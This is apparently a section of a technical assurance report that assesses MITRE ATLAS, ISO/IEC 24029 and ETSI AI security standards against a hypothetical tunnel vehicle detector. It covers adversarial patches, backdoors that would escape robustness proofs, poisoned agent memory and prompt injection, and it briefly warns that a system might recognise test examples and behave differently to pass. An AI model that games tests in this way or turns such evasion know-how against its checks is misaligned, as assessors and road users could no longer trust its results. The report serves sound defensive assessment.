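MITRE labels 18 of the 68 case studies as incidents and 50 as exercises. Going by the descriptions, four of the incidents involve people getting past a face or image check, and two involve contaminated data. Most of the others concern stolen credentials, malicious software or misuse of language models. None of the incidents involves a computed patch, a backdoor in a vision model or a traffic camera.

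MITRE's label of "incident" or "exercise" is not enough to show whether an entry is evidence of a real attack, so anyone citing one for that purpose should read it first. MITRE classes a security lapse at the facial recognition company Clearview AI as an incident, although the people who got in were outside researchers. Another incident involves malicious code that got into an Amazon programming tool but failed to run because of a syntax error. MITRE lists a third case as an exercise, although Trend Micro, the security company that submitted it, describes it as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack".

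Even with perfect labels, 18 incidents would not give an attack rate, because nobody knows how many systems were exposed or how many attacks went unrecorded. The entries also differ too much in scale to be counted as equal units. One describes a single fraudster who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims. Another covers campaigns in which three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy the abilities of Anthropic's Claude models. In 2020 Microsoft quoted a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 30 per cent of cyberattacks on AI through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples. ATLAS has no figures that could confirm or refute that prediction.

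The relative frequencies of attacks in ATLAS are no more reliable, because some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Suppose one evasion in 10 reaches ATLAS but only one poisoning in 1,000, since a good backdoor stays hidden. The four evasions and two poisonings on record would then represent 40 evasions and 2,000 poisonings. These reporting rates are invented, but nobody has real ones.

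The contents of ATLAS also depend on who reports. Security companies supply many of the entries, and they look at the products their customers use. If a road operator's system failed to detect a patched vehicle, the operator would probably log an ordinary detection failure. Even an operator who suspected an attack might prefer not to publish the details. We would therefore expect ATLAS to have no entries on tunnels, as is the case, whether or not anyone attacks them.

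### The turn to agents and language models

MITRE (2023) announced a focus on generative AI, again with Microsoft. Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS then added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, developed with the security company Zenity, all concerning generative models or agents. They include planting false material in an agent's memory and stealing passwords from its configuration files.

Much of the recent work comes through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which runs research projects with member organisations. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe the Center's Secure AI project, which began in 2024. By their count, the project helped to develop, update and expand ATLAS with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also made it easier for outsiders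 to submit material and added a filter for maturity levels. Its first scenarios for rehearsing attacks included prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a chatbot. Five of the project's 16 named contributors are banks, and none is a carmaker or road operator.

The project also helped produce MITRE's first rapid report on emerging incidents, an investigation of OpenClaw that the Center published in February 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can act on its user's computer without continuous supervision. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team mapped reported incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. "Likeliest" in the title refers to a handful of cases involving one product. The data file has four entries on OpenClaw, all of which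 MITRE labels as exercises.

All this makes sense as a response to what companies are deploying, but it gives the tunnel's developer little new material. Of the 35 case studies added since version 5.0.0, two describe attacks that evade a classifier, both with deepfaked faces, and none describes contaminated training data. A search for "poisoned" still returns many recent entries, but they concern poisoned tools, add-on skills and prompt templates, which change what an agent or language model does without altering its training data.

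ATLAS still lists the older techniques, and MITRE revised the entry on training data poisoning as recently as July 2026. The shift may only reflect where people are looking, so it isn't evidence that evasion and poisoning have become rarer. Because of the shift, a developer who relies on ATLAS for news of attacks on vision systems should also follow the research literature.

### ATLAS in the tunnel's argument

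A table with one row per technique could support a claim of coverage, much as the table of NIST classes does. MITRE tags each technique with the platforms it applies to. The claim should cover techniques tagged "Enterprise" as well as those tagged "Predictive AI", because Physical Countermeasures, the entry that mentions printed patterns, carries only the "Enterprise" tag. The extra rows also help identify risks to training data. Clearview's lapse exposed keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples, and MITRE warns that someone with access to training data could cause misclassifications. A badly configured server could likewise put the tunnel's images at risk, even if the supplier is honest.

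Case studies are most useful as defeaters. If the developer writes "attackers cannot evade a commercial vision system with physical objects", the face identification exercise is a specific reason to doubt it. One sound example is enough for that purpose, so the bias in the collection does not matter. The developer still has to argue whether the attack would work on this network, at these distances and in this light.

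An assessor should reject the argument that the risk is low because ATLAS contains no attack on a tunnel, even if the conclusion is true. ATLAS is a collection of volunteered reports, not a survey, so an attack's absence from it is weak grounds for calling the risk low.

MITRE's link between a countermeasure and a technique is a reason to try the countermeasure, but the developer has to repeat the patch trials to find out how much it helps. Mitigations in the NIST taxonomy have the same limit.

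## ISO/IEC 24029: tests and proofs of neural network robustness

The developer can use the methods in the ISO/IEC 24029 series to find out how well a countermeasure works on the tunnel's own network. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview of assessment methods. Europe's standards organisations adopted it in December 2023. Part 2, from August 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3 covers statistical methods and is still a draft.

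The draft of Part 3 is dated 8 December 2025, and the Finnish standards body accepted comments on the ISO/IEC text until 6 April 2026. ISO/IEC lists it at stage 40.60, the close of voting, but the wording can still change, and the draft carries a warning that it must not be called an International Standard. It is the easiest of the three parts for an outsider to check, because the Greek standards body put the whole text online for comment, while Parts 1 and 2 are for sale with free samples.

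### From "any circumstances" to a test

In Part 1, ISO/IEC defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing equally well "under any circumstances". According to a note, the document mainly concerns changes in the input data, but the definition also covers hardware failure. Taken literally, the definition would require the tunnel's detector to keep working with soot on the lens or the power off. No number of successful tests could establish that the detector maintains its performance under all circumstances, so an assessor should object to an assurance case that claims "the detector is robust as defined in ISO/IEC 24029".

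The workflow in Part 1 leads to something testable. It has six steps:

1. **State the goal.** The developer decides what to test, which metrics to use and what result would count as success. Other stakeholders may have to approve these criteria. For the tunnel, the goal might be: "With a printed pattern of up to one square metre on the vehicle, the detector misses at most 5 in 100 stopped vehicles."
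2. **Plan the tests.** The developer writes a protocol covering the reasons for the tests, their design, the planned analysis and the record-keeping. For more detail on its contents, ISO/IEC points to the definition of a clinical investigation plan in another ISO standard.
3. **Run the tests,** in the real world, in simulation or both.
4. **Analyse the outcomes** with the metrics from the first step.
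5. **Interpret the results.**
6. **Decide whether the network met the goal.** If it did not, the developer returns to an earlier step.

The first step narrows the scope most, replacing "any circumstances" with one kind of pattern in one tunnel and adding a number. The number is invented for this example, and a real developer would have to justify theirs.

ISO/IEC warns against vague goals such as robustness to "inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained", because a network could meet that goal completely or not at all depending on the inputs. The suggested improvement adds that the inputs come from the same domain, that they can be physically realisable or hypothetical, and that the metrics can come from a list in the document. It still gives no size of change or threshold, so the tunnel's developer needs to be more specific than this. The developer also needs to choose metrics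 carefully, because Part 1 describes many for classifiers, such as the share of real positives that the network finds, but excludes the usual measures for locating objects in images.

The last step can be abused, because after a failure the developer may add goals, modify the metrics or plan new tests. There can be good reasons for each, but a developer who keeps changing the metrics will probably find one that the network passes. The evidence in the assurance case should therefore include the failed rounds. Under the draft of Part 3, which is somewhat stricter, the organisation must set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. However, if it sets none at the outset, it may choose one during development, after evaluating the network's baseline performance.

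### What each family of methods can support

Part 1 sorts assessment methods into three families. Statistical methods measure performance on specified datasets, and their results are reproducible. Formal methods prove a property over a domain, a defined set of possible inputs. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, and another team may not get the same result. According to ISO/IEC, each method gives only a partial indication of robustness, and practitioners do not use any of them to assess robustness as a whole.

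| Family | Question in the tunnel | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | How often does the detector miss a vehicle when conditions change? | With stated confidence, the miss rate is below a stated figure for vehicles, patches and conditions like those in the test data |
| Formal | Can any change within a set limit alter the output? | No change within the limit alters the output for these images |
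| Empirical | What happens when people stop patched vehicles in the tunnel? | In these trials, with these vehicles and patches, the system closed the tunnel |

Patch trials can be statistical or empirical. A trial is statistical if the developer fixes a set of patches and positions in advance and counts the misses, which allows another laboratory to repeat the work. It is empirical if the developer hires a skilled team to improvise. The outcome then depends on the team, but the team may find something that a fixed set would not.

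For statistical work, the draft of Part 3 describes a useful kind of dataset, made up of pairs that differ only in the condition under test. In the tunnel, each pair would show the same vehicle in the same place and light, with and without a patch. If the network detects 950 of 1,000 vehicles without patches and 910 with them, the drop is 4 percentage points. If the developer set the threshold at 5, the network would be robust in this respect by ISO/IEC's criterion. A network that detects 550 and 510 would also pass, although it misses nearly half the vehicles. The claim should therefore state the miss rate with patches as well as the drop.

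The draft also requires organisations to test meaningful combinations of conditions. A patch that fails in bright light may work when one of the tunnel's lamps is out, and separate tests of patches and lighting would not reveal this.

Another statistical approach estimates the probability that a small change to an image will alter the output. Some techniques concentrate sampling on rare failures to measure very low probabilities. These approaches can find counterexamples, but ISO/IEC acknowledges that they are "not sound", meaning that they can miss failures.

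Random sampling can miss inputs that fool a network, which matters much more for security than for safety. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each value can move up or down by at most two brightness levels, the image has up to 5^3,072 variants, or about 10^2,147. Suppose only one variant in 10^100 fools the network. Random sampling would almost certainly never find one, but about 10^2,047 would exist, and an attacker who knows the weights can calculate which changes to try. A tiny failure probability under random noise is therefore good evidence that the network tolerates such noise, but not that it resists attackers.

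Empirical methods support the narrowest claims, but they can test parts of the tunnel that the other methods leave out. ISO/IEC defines a field trial as a trial of a new system in the actual situations for which it is intended, possibly with a restricted group of users. If the developer closes the tunnel for a night and parks patched vehicles in it, the trial includes the real lenses, the printer's colours and the link to the barriers. A miss would be hard to dismiss, but if the system detects every patched vehicle, the trial shows only that those patches failed that night.

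### Proving that an output stays the same

In the proposal that led to Part 2, ISO/IEC justified using proofs by stating that testing every input would be ideal, but that there are too many inputs or no clear limit to them. A proof can cover an enormous set of inputs without running the network on each one.

The most common property concerns small changes around one image. Let *f* be the network, *x* an image and *e* the perturbation bound, which is the largest change to an input that a robustness test or proof covers. The property is:

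*f*(*x'*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x'* such that ‖*x'* − *x*‖ ≤ *e*

The vertical bars stand for a distance between two images. Many proofs use the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Specialists call this property local robustness because it concerns the neighbourhood of one image.

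Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 treats robustness as a form of stability, the extent to which an output remains the same when the inputs change. A stability criterion must state at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. This helps an assurance case because the developer must state the bound in the claim itself, rather than write "the network is stable" and leave the bound in an appendix. The developer can also ask how large a region around a given image is stable.

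A stable network can still perform badly. A tunnel network that never reports a vehicle is perfectly stable, and a proof of local robustness around an image that the network gets wrong shows only that it gives the same wrong answer for nearby images. The developer should therefore count proofs only for images on which the network gives the right answer.

The free samples of Parts 1 and 2 end before the clauses on how the proof tools work, but researchers have described the tools publicly. There are two basic approaches, and many tools combine them.

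A solver treats the network as a set of equations. In many networks, each artificial neuron computes a weighted sum *z* and outputs max(0, *z*), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output *z*). The developer adds the limits on the input and has the solver search for an image within those limits that changes the network's answer. Such an image is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property. Each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases. Thirty such neurons give over a billion cases, though a good solver can rule out many of them together.

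Abstract interpretation avoids the separate cases by calculating with ranges. For example, a toy network has one input *x*, one neuron *h* = max(0, *x* − 0.5) and one output *s* = *x* − *h*, and it reports a vehicle when *s* is above 0.35. The test image has *x* = 0.5 and the bound is 0.1, so *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *h* lies between 0 and 0.1. Subtracting the largest possible *h* from the smallest possible *x* gives a lowest output of 0.3, which is below 0.35.

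The result is "unknown", which doesn't mean that the network can fail. The calculation combined *x* = 0.4 with *h* = 0.1, but *h* is 0 when *x* is 0.4, so the ranges include some outputs that can't occur. Because they also include every real output, a lowest value above 0.35 would have given the developer a proof.

A tool can then split the problem. For *x* between 0.4 and 0.5, *h* is 0 and the output is at least 0.4. For *x* between 0.5 and 0.6, *h* is at most 0.1 and the output is at least 0.4. The output is therefore above 0.35 in both halves, which proves the property. This method is called branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading tools combine it with methods that calculate tighter ranges. PyRAT, a French tool, splits the inputs for small networks and the on-or-off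 cases of neurons for larger ones.

A real network may need more splits than the available time allows. The tool then returns "unknown", meaning it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample. In the competition, a correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, an unknown result or a timeout scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. An assurance case should be just as strict. If a tool proves the property for 700 of the tunnel's images, finds counterexamples for 100 and returns "unknown" for 200, the developer can claim that it holds for 700, although the true number may be as high as 900.

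### What 1,000 proofs would show about the tunnel

Suppose that a tool proves the property at 2/255 for 1,000 test images of stopped vehicles, all of which the network detects. This result is stronger than any test in one respect, because it shows that no change of at most 2/255 to those images will hide the vehicle, even if the change comes from an attack published later.

This guarantee does not cover a printed patch. A patch can turn a dark part of a vehicle white, which changes some pixel values by nearly the full 255 steps. The proof covers only small changes to pixel values across the image, so it does not apply to a large change, even one confined to a small region.

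The proofs also guarantee nothing about the next vehicle to stop in the tunnel. ISO/IEC lists this as a drawback of local robustness, since the guarantee does not extend even to other samples in the same dataset. The developer can partly compensate for this with statistics. If the 1,000 images are independent and typical of the tunnel, and the tool proved the property for all of them, then with 95 per cent confidence at least 99.7 per cent of similar images have the property too. That is a reasonable claim about very small changes to ordinary images, but it does not cover patches either.

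The alternative is global robustness, a guarantee over all possible inputs. ISO/IEC gives aircraft collision avoidance as a suitable case, because each input has a meaning and engineers can state its valid range. A single pixel value has no such meaning, so it is hard to write down which combinations of three million pixel values show a stopped vehicle.

The developer could instead try to prove the right local property by letting the pixels in a patch-sized region take any value and fixing the rest. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels would leave 30,000 color values free to vary, and the developer would have to repeat the proof for each position of the patch. Today's tools would probably return "unknown" for a network of useful size. Even a successful proof would assume that the rest of the image stayed the same, but passing headlights would change it.

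Proofs about physical changes are possible but can cover only a very small range. In one set of problems from Ladner and colleagues, on indoor object recognition, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about a four-thousandth of a degree, and a passing lorry could easily shake a tunnel camera more than that.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The competition provides the best recent evidence on scale. In 2025, eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition had 11 teams, 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total. The networks ranged from about 100 adjustable parameters to 138 million.

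The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many inputs can vary as well as on its size, so the tools can't necessarily verify every network with 138 million parameters. The largest network, an image classifier of that size called VGG-16, accounts for only 18 of the problems, and some of these allow changes to just one pixel. Another set includes networks of up to 68 million parameters that generate pictures of a vehicle ahead and estimate its distance, but only five inputs vary.

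Results on small photographs are a better guide for the tunnel. The contributor of one problem set trained image classifiers to make proofs easier, and checked each classifier on 10,000 test images with the tool that later won the competition, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images | Network | Bound | Ordinary accuracy | Proved correct within bound | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
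| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger images in 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues describe the classifiers as state-of-the-art for proofs of this kind. Even so, raising the bound from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowers the standard network's ordinary accuracy by over 26 points. A tunnel operator would hardly accept a detector that lost that much accuracy to gain a guarantee about barely visible changes.

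The timeouts also mean that the proofs do not show which of the networks in the first two rows is more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the standard network would reach 72.62 per cent and the wide one 74.61 per cent. If none were, the standard network would be ahead by nearly six points. A one-megapixel tunnel image has nearly 1,000 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the developer should expect more unknowns, though the increase depends on the network and the bound.

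ISO/IEC states that formal methods apply to all types of neural network, but acknowledges problems of scale and singles out transformers as difficult. Self-attention, the step in which a transformer weighs each part of the input against the other parts, makes the output harder to bound. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have only two and three layers, and are about 60 and 62 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. The contributors shrank them and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible.

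They did the same with YOLO, a family of object detectors and the closest match in the competition to the tunnel's network. The competition version takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller core than the original. The property to be proved suits a detector, since it requires that at least one predicted box still identify the object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the image. The tunnel's developer could use the same property, but proving it for a smaller copy would not prove it for the network that runs in the tunnel.

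An assessor also has to trust the tool. Verifiers can contain bugs, and the competition includes problems with known answers to expose them. One entrant, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after sampling the network's outputs, an approach its author calls high-confidence but unsound. Vibecheck, which finished second, was written with an AI programming tool over two months. Vibecheck's score is some evidence that it works, but the assurance case still needs a reason to believe its answer on the tunnel's network. A second, independently written verifier would be a sensible check.

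Rounding is a subtler problem because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round each result. Developers may also store the weights at lower precision to make the network run faster in the tunnel. A proof about the original network then applies to a slightly different function from the one in use. The draft of Part 3 recommends statistical tests to check whether such changes have affected robustness.

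### Where the series leaves the developer alone

The developer chooses the perturbation bound, and a smaller bound makes a proof easier. A bound of 2/255 is common in research because it makes results comparable, but the tunnel's attackers may exceed it. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC recommends that the organisation describe and justify the intensity of the changes it considers, but gives no figure for any application. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues for more context-sensitive robustness standards under the EU's AI Act.

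The draft of Part 3 covers how to measure adversarial robustness in only one short clause. It suggests counting misclassifications under a fixed maximum change to the input and names some standard attack methods, including projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. The clause does not tell testers to tailor the attack to the system's defences or say how many attempts are enough. The developer therefore has to specify in the test protocol that the attacker knows about any patch filter.

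The draft also describes adversarial examples as inputs with "slight perturbations" and places them under robustness within the system's intended domain. A large printed patch does not fit this description well. The developer needs to state whether the intended domain includes vehicles with such a patch, or the tests may omit them by accident.

The draft does not mention poisoning, and the stability property concerns changes to the input after training. A network with a backdoor could pass all 1,000 proofs, because none of the test images contains the trigger sticker and adding it would exceed the bound.

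Some of the statistical methods vary the training data, but at random. In bootstrap resampling, the developer draws new training sets from the original one, retrains the network on each and checks how much the performance varies. If 1,000 of the supplier's 100,000 images are contaminated, each new set of the same size will contain about 1,000 contaminated images, counting repeats. The retrained networks could all learn the same backdoor and show no variation in performance.

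The relevance property in Part 2, which concerns which inputs most influence the output, might help a little. ISO/IEC gives the example of checking that a network identifies a vehicle from a part such as its wheels. If the check showed that a sticker influenced the output more than the vehicle did, the developer would have reason to investigate. But the developer would need an image with the right sticker to discover this, and experts can disagree about which results are acceptable. ISO/IEC suggests they could settle such disagreements by voting.

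The effects on the whole tunnel system also need a separate argument. A camera records many images of a stopped vehicle, and the system may need only a few detections to raise the alarm. A patch stays on the vehicle, so a pattern that causes a miss in one image may cause one in all of them. If the misses were independent, a network that failed on one image in ten would almost never miss the vehicle for a full minute. Neither a proof for single images nor an average miss rate shows whether the misses are independent.

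Part 2 does cover systems that act over several steps, through a property called reachability, which concerns whether a system can end up in a dangerous state, such as an aircraft on a collision course. Checking this property requires a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. For the tunnel, that model would have to include the barriers, the traffic and the operator. Part 3 has a simpler approach, which allows an organisation to achieve robustness partly through its procedures, such as handing control to an operator when the network receives an unusual input. The developer can then test how reliably the system recognises such inputs, but still has to show that the operator would notice the warning and close the tunnel in time.

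## ETSI's work on securing AI, from problem statement to baseline requirements

The ISO/IEC methods assess a finished network but do not cover where its training images came from, who checks the supplier, or what the road operator does when an update changes the network's behaviour. ETSI's documents on securing AI cover more of these questions. The early ones describe threats and defences, and the latest, EN 304 223, sets requirements for the organisations that build and run AI systems.

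### From an industry group to a technical committee

ETSI began this work with an industry group whose reports carried limited authority. According to a disclaimer in ETSI's *Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), the text represents the views of the members who took part, not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership. A permanent technical committee then took over the group's work programme. The committee first met in December 2023, according to its chair, Cadzow, in *Polish presidency AI workshop*.

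The committee has since reissued several of the group's reports. ETSI's *Problem Statement* (2025) replaces a report from December 2020. It divides the life of a machine learning system into nine stages, from acquiring data to updating the deployed model, and considers threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability across these stages. ETSI regards training as the most critical stage because it establishes the system's baseline behaviour.

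The tunnel's developer could use the nine life-cycle stages as a strategy in the assurance case, arguing over each stage instead of each attack. This would cover some questions that a list of attacks might not. For example, a contaminated image could enter the training data when the supplier collects the images, when someone labels them or when the developer retrains the network two years later, and the developer needs different evidence for each.

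ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) has separate headings for sources of data, curation, training and testing, deployment and exchange. The developer and the image supplier could go through these together and ask who can alter an image at each point. ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a Technical Specification, can help with terminology, which varies even within ETSI's own work. The problem statement uses "full knowledge", "partial knowledge" and "zero knowledge" for white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks. A "zero knowledge" attacker still knows the system's inputs and outputs, which anyone could learn by stopping in the tunnel and watching whether the barriers come down.

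### Defences, and two meanings of poisoning

ETSI's *Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) is the committee's edition of the group's survey of defences. It has 96 references, the newest of which date from 2021, so a developer should check for later work before relying on it. ETSI separates defences that change the model from "model-agnostic" ones, which leave it alone. These are the approaches for the two attacks in the tunnel:

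| Attack | Defences that change the model | Defences that leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Enhancing data quality; data sanitisation; trigger detection; model restoration | Trigger detection; trigger deactivation; backdoor detection |
| Evasion | Data preprocessing; model hardening; robustness evaluation | Detection of adversarial examples; input restoration; output restoration |

The distinction matters if the developer cannot change the network after installation, perhaps because a retrained network would need fresh approval. Only the right-hand column is then available. (The report has a sentence about this situation that names the other category, but that contradicts ETSI's own definitions and is presumably a slip.)

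In the assurance case, the table can support a justification element. The developer gives a reason for using or rejecting each approach, so an assessor can see that the choice was deliberate. The developer can sensibly organise these reasons under the criteria ETSI uses to compare defences, which are their effect on accuracy, their overhead and the robustness they provide. ETSI also notes that researchers are still studying how defences against different attacks interfere with one another, so if the developer adds a trigger filter to an adversarially trained network, the patch trials should test the two together.

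One statement in the survey could badly mislead the tunnel's developer. ETSI writes that poisoning attacks "are easy to detect during the testing phase" if the input data are stable and the model is rarely updated, and the tunnel seems to meet both conditions. But ETSI uses "poisoning" here for attacks that degrade a model's performance, and treats backdoors as a separate kind of attack. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues count backdoors as poisoning, as this report does. A developer who quoted ETSI's sentence with the NIST definition in mind would be claiming that backdoors are easy to detect, which ETSI does not say.

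The statement also assumes a large and representative test set. For attacks on a subset of inputs, ETSI recommends finer testing, such as measuring performance for each class separately. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 vehicles in a test set are white vans. A clean network misses 1 per cent of all vehicles, or 100. A contaminated network misses 60 of the vans and 1 per cent of the other vehicles, or 158 in total. Its overall miss rate of about 1.6 per cent would look normal to anyone who had no clean network for comparison. Its 30 per cent miss rate for white vans would stand out, although neither figure would reveal a backdoor.

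The most direct defence in the survey is to take data from a controlled environment, where ETSI considers the risk of manipulation much lower. The developer could park its own vehicles in the tunnel and photograph them for at least part of the training set.

### How to design a security test

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) splits a security test into a technique for generating attack inputs, a test oracle (a way to decide whether the system passed) and a criterion for stopping. The report covers only the learned component, although ETSI says that testers also need to check how the component works with the rest of the system. A developer who follows the report will therefore not have tested the link between the detector and the barriers.

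The report compares 20 ways of generating adversarial examples. Twelve need full knowledge of the network and eight need none. ETSI rates them by how much computation they need, how many queries they make and the quality of the examples, which depends partly on how close an altered input stays to the original. Closeness helps an attacker who wants to escape notice, but is of little use to one who sticks a patch on a lorry. None of the 20 is a patch attack. The nearest is probably the universal perturbation, a single change that fools a network on many images, since a printed pattern also has to work from many positions. The introduction recommends extending security testing to the training data, but the techniques in the report attack models that are already trained.

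Finding an oracle is easy when the tester has parked the vehicle, because the tester knows the right answer. It is harder for ordinary, unlabelled footage. One solution is metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks a relation between two outputs. For instance, if the network finds a vehicle in an image, it should also find it in the mirror image. Another solution is differential testing, in which the tester runs a second system and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. ETSI (2024) warns that the second system may have undiscovered errors of its own. For the tunnel, a further problem is that adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and a patch that fools both would produce no disagreement.

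The stopping criterion bears most directly on the assurance case, because an assessor will ask why the testers stopped when they did. Software testers often stop once their tests have exercised a certain share of the code, and researchers have devised similar coverage measures for neural networks. One of them divides the range of each neuron's output on the training images into *k* equal sections and counts how many sections the test images reach. If *k* is 5 and the test images produce values in four of a neuron's sections, the tests have covered 80 per cent of that neuron's range.

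High coverage sounds reassuring, but ETSI, drawing on work by Dong and colleagues, does not consider such measures sufficient when the aim is a more robust network. ETSI proposes measures of robustness as stopping criteria, together with a goal that someone sets before testing. One of these measures is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest *K* for which

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖ ≤ *K* ‖*x* − *y*‖

for all inputs *x* and *y*. It limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Suppose that the tunnel network gives a vehicle a score of 0.9, reports anything above 0.5 and has a constant of 2 under the ℓ2 norm. No change smaller than 0.4/2 = 0.2 can then hide the vehicle. The patch of 100 by 100 pixels in the earlier example had a norm of about 87, so this guarantee would be no help against it. ETSI adds that the constant may be expensive or infeasible to calculate.

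ETSI also warns assessors to make sure that the system does not recognise the test examples and behave differently in order to pass. For the patch trials, this is a good reason to have someone other than the developer design some of the patches and keep them secret until the day of the trial.

### From the UK code to a European Standard

Unlike the technical reports, the baseline requirements grew out of a voluntary British code of practice on AI cyber security, on which the UK consulted internationally in 2024. ETSI turned this work into the Technical Specification TS 104 223 in April 2025. The approval procedure for the European Standard, EN 304 223, then ran from September to December, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. In January 2026 Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, reported that the UK would soon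 update its code to match. ETSI still refers to "the voluntary Code" in the standard's definition of one of the roles. ETSI (2025) has also compared its work programme with the EU's AI Act.

EN 304 223 groups 13 principles into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle has numbered provisions, most of which name the party responsible. In the tunnel, the company that trains the network is the Developer and the road operator is the System Operator. The image supplier is a Data Custodian because it controls the integrity of data that the system needs. Control room staff are End-users.

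Drivers are harder to place. The closest category seems to be "Affected entities", but ETSI defines these as individuals and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect. A driver who meets a closed barrier, or an open one with a stopped lorry behind it, is directly affected. The definition may be a drafting error. Either way, the standard offers drivers little beyond a recommendation to support affected entities during and after an incident.

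### What kind of provisions they are

EN 304 223 has 72 provisions, counting sub-provisions separately. For an assurance case, it helps to divide them into three types, although ETSI does not sort them this way. A process provision concerns what an organisation does or records, such as training its staff. A property provision concerns the characteristics of the system or its infrastructure. A disclosure provision obliges one party to inform another.

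| Phase | Process | Property | Disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 19 | 5 | 2 | 26 |
| Development | 21 | 5 | 5 | 31 |
| Deployment | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Maintenance | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| End of life | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 10 | 11 | 72 |

Some provisions mix types, so each is counted once, under its main type. For example, the provision to supply and announce security updates counts as process. Another reader might classify several differently, but process would still be by far the largest group. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall", which marks a requirement in ETSI's usage, and the other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation.

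Most of the property provisions concern permissions, access to data, separate environments for development, or human oversight. Only provision 5.1.2-2 is about how the model itself handles a crafted input. Provision 5.1.4-3 could also matter, because a developer who relies on control-room staff to catch what the cameras miss has to design and verify the technical measures that let them do so.

Of the disclosure provisions, 5.1.3-2 is the most useful for the tunnel. If the Developer identifies a threat it cannot resolve, it has to tell the System Operator, who has to tell the End-users. Without this provision, an open defeater in the assurance case, such as "an attack outside the NIST list", might stay in the developer's files instead of reaching the people watching the screens.

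### Five provisions applied to the tunnel

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that the system's design and implementation allow it to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and counts data poisoning as one type. The provision therefore covers both the printed patch and the contaminated images. It is the standard's closest match to the sub-claim that a patch does not prevent detection.

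To prove conformity, the developer would need the results of the patch trials, the inspection of the images and a test of what happens when the network fails, all of which were needed anyway. The provision supplies a claim, but the developer has to supply the evidence and decide how much a system has to withstand, since ETSI gives no measure.

An assessor might also accept weaker evidence. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests meeting this provision by modelling threats during design, choosing standard controls, documenting them and linking each to specific test cases. The resulting list of controls and test results would support the claim that "every control the developer chose works as intended in its tests". This evidence is useful, but a patch that none of the controls addresses could still hide a vehicle.

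Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage security risks. ETSI recommends that threat modelling address attacks specific to AI, "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". The last two are privacy attacks, which reveal information about the training data. The list gives only examples, and it omits evasion, the most obvious threat to a camera system. However, ETSI refers readers of this principle to MITRE ATLAS and the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy, which both cover evasion. ETSI's guide also names evasion among the threats to consider for a fraud detection system.

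The omission matters because people copy examples. A developer could write a threat model around the three named attacks, review it every year and plausibly claim conformity without considering a patch. The proof of conformity would be the threat model with its review dates. It supports the claim that "the developer and the operator have analysed threats to the system and keep the analysis up to date". The table of NIST classes is better evidence for the separate claim that the analysis is good. The guide also recommends recording the likelihood of each threat, which the developer will have to estimate because neither NIST nor MITRE provides figures.

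Provision 5.1.3-4 recommends that developers and operators continuously monitor their infrastructure "according to risk appetite". ETSI then adds that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls. It does not say higher than what, but presumably means conventional software. If risk always remains, "withstand" in provision 5.1.2-2 can hardly mean resisting every attack.

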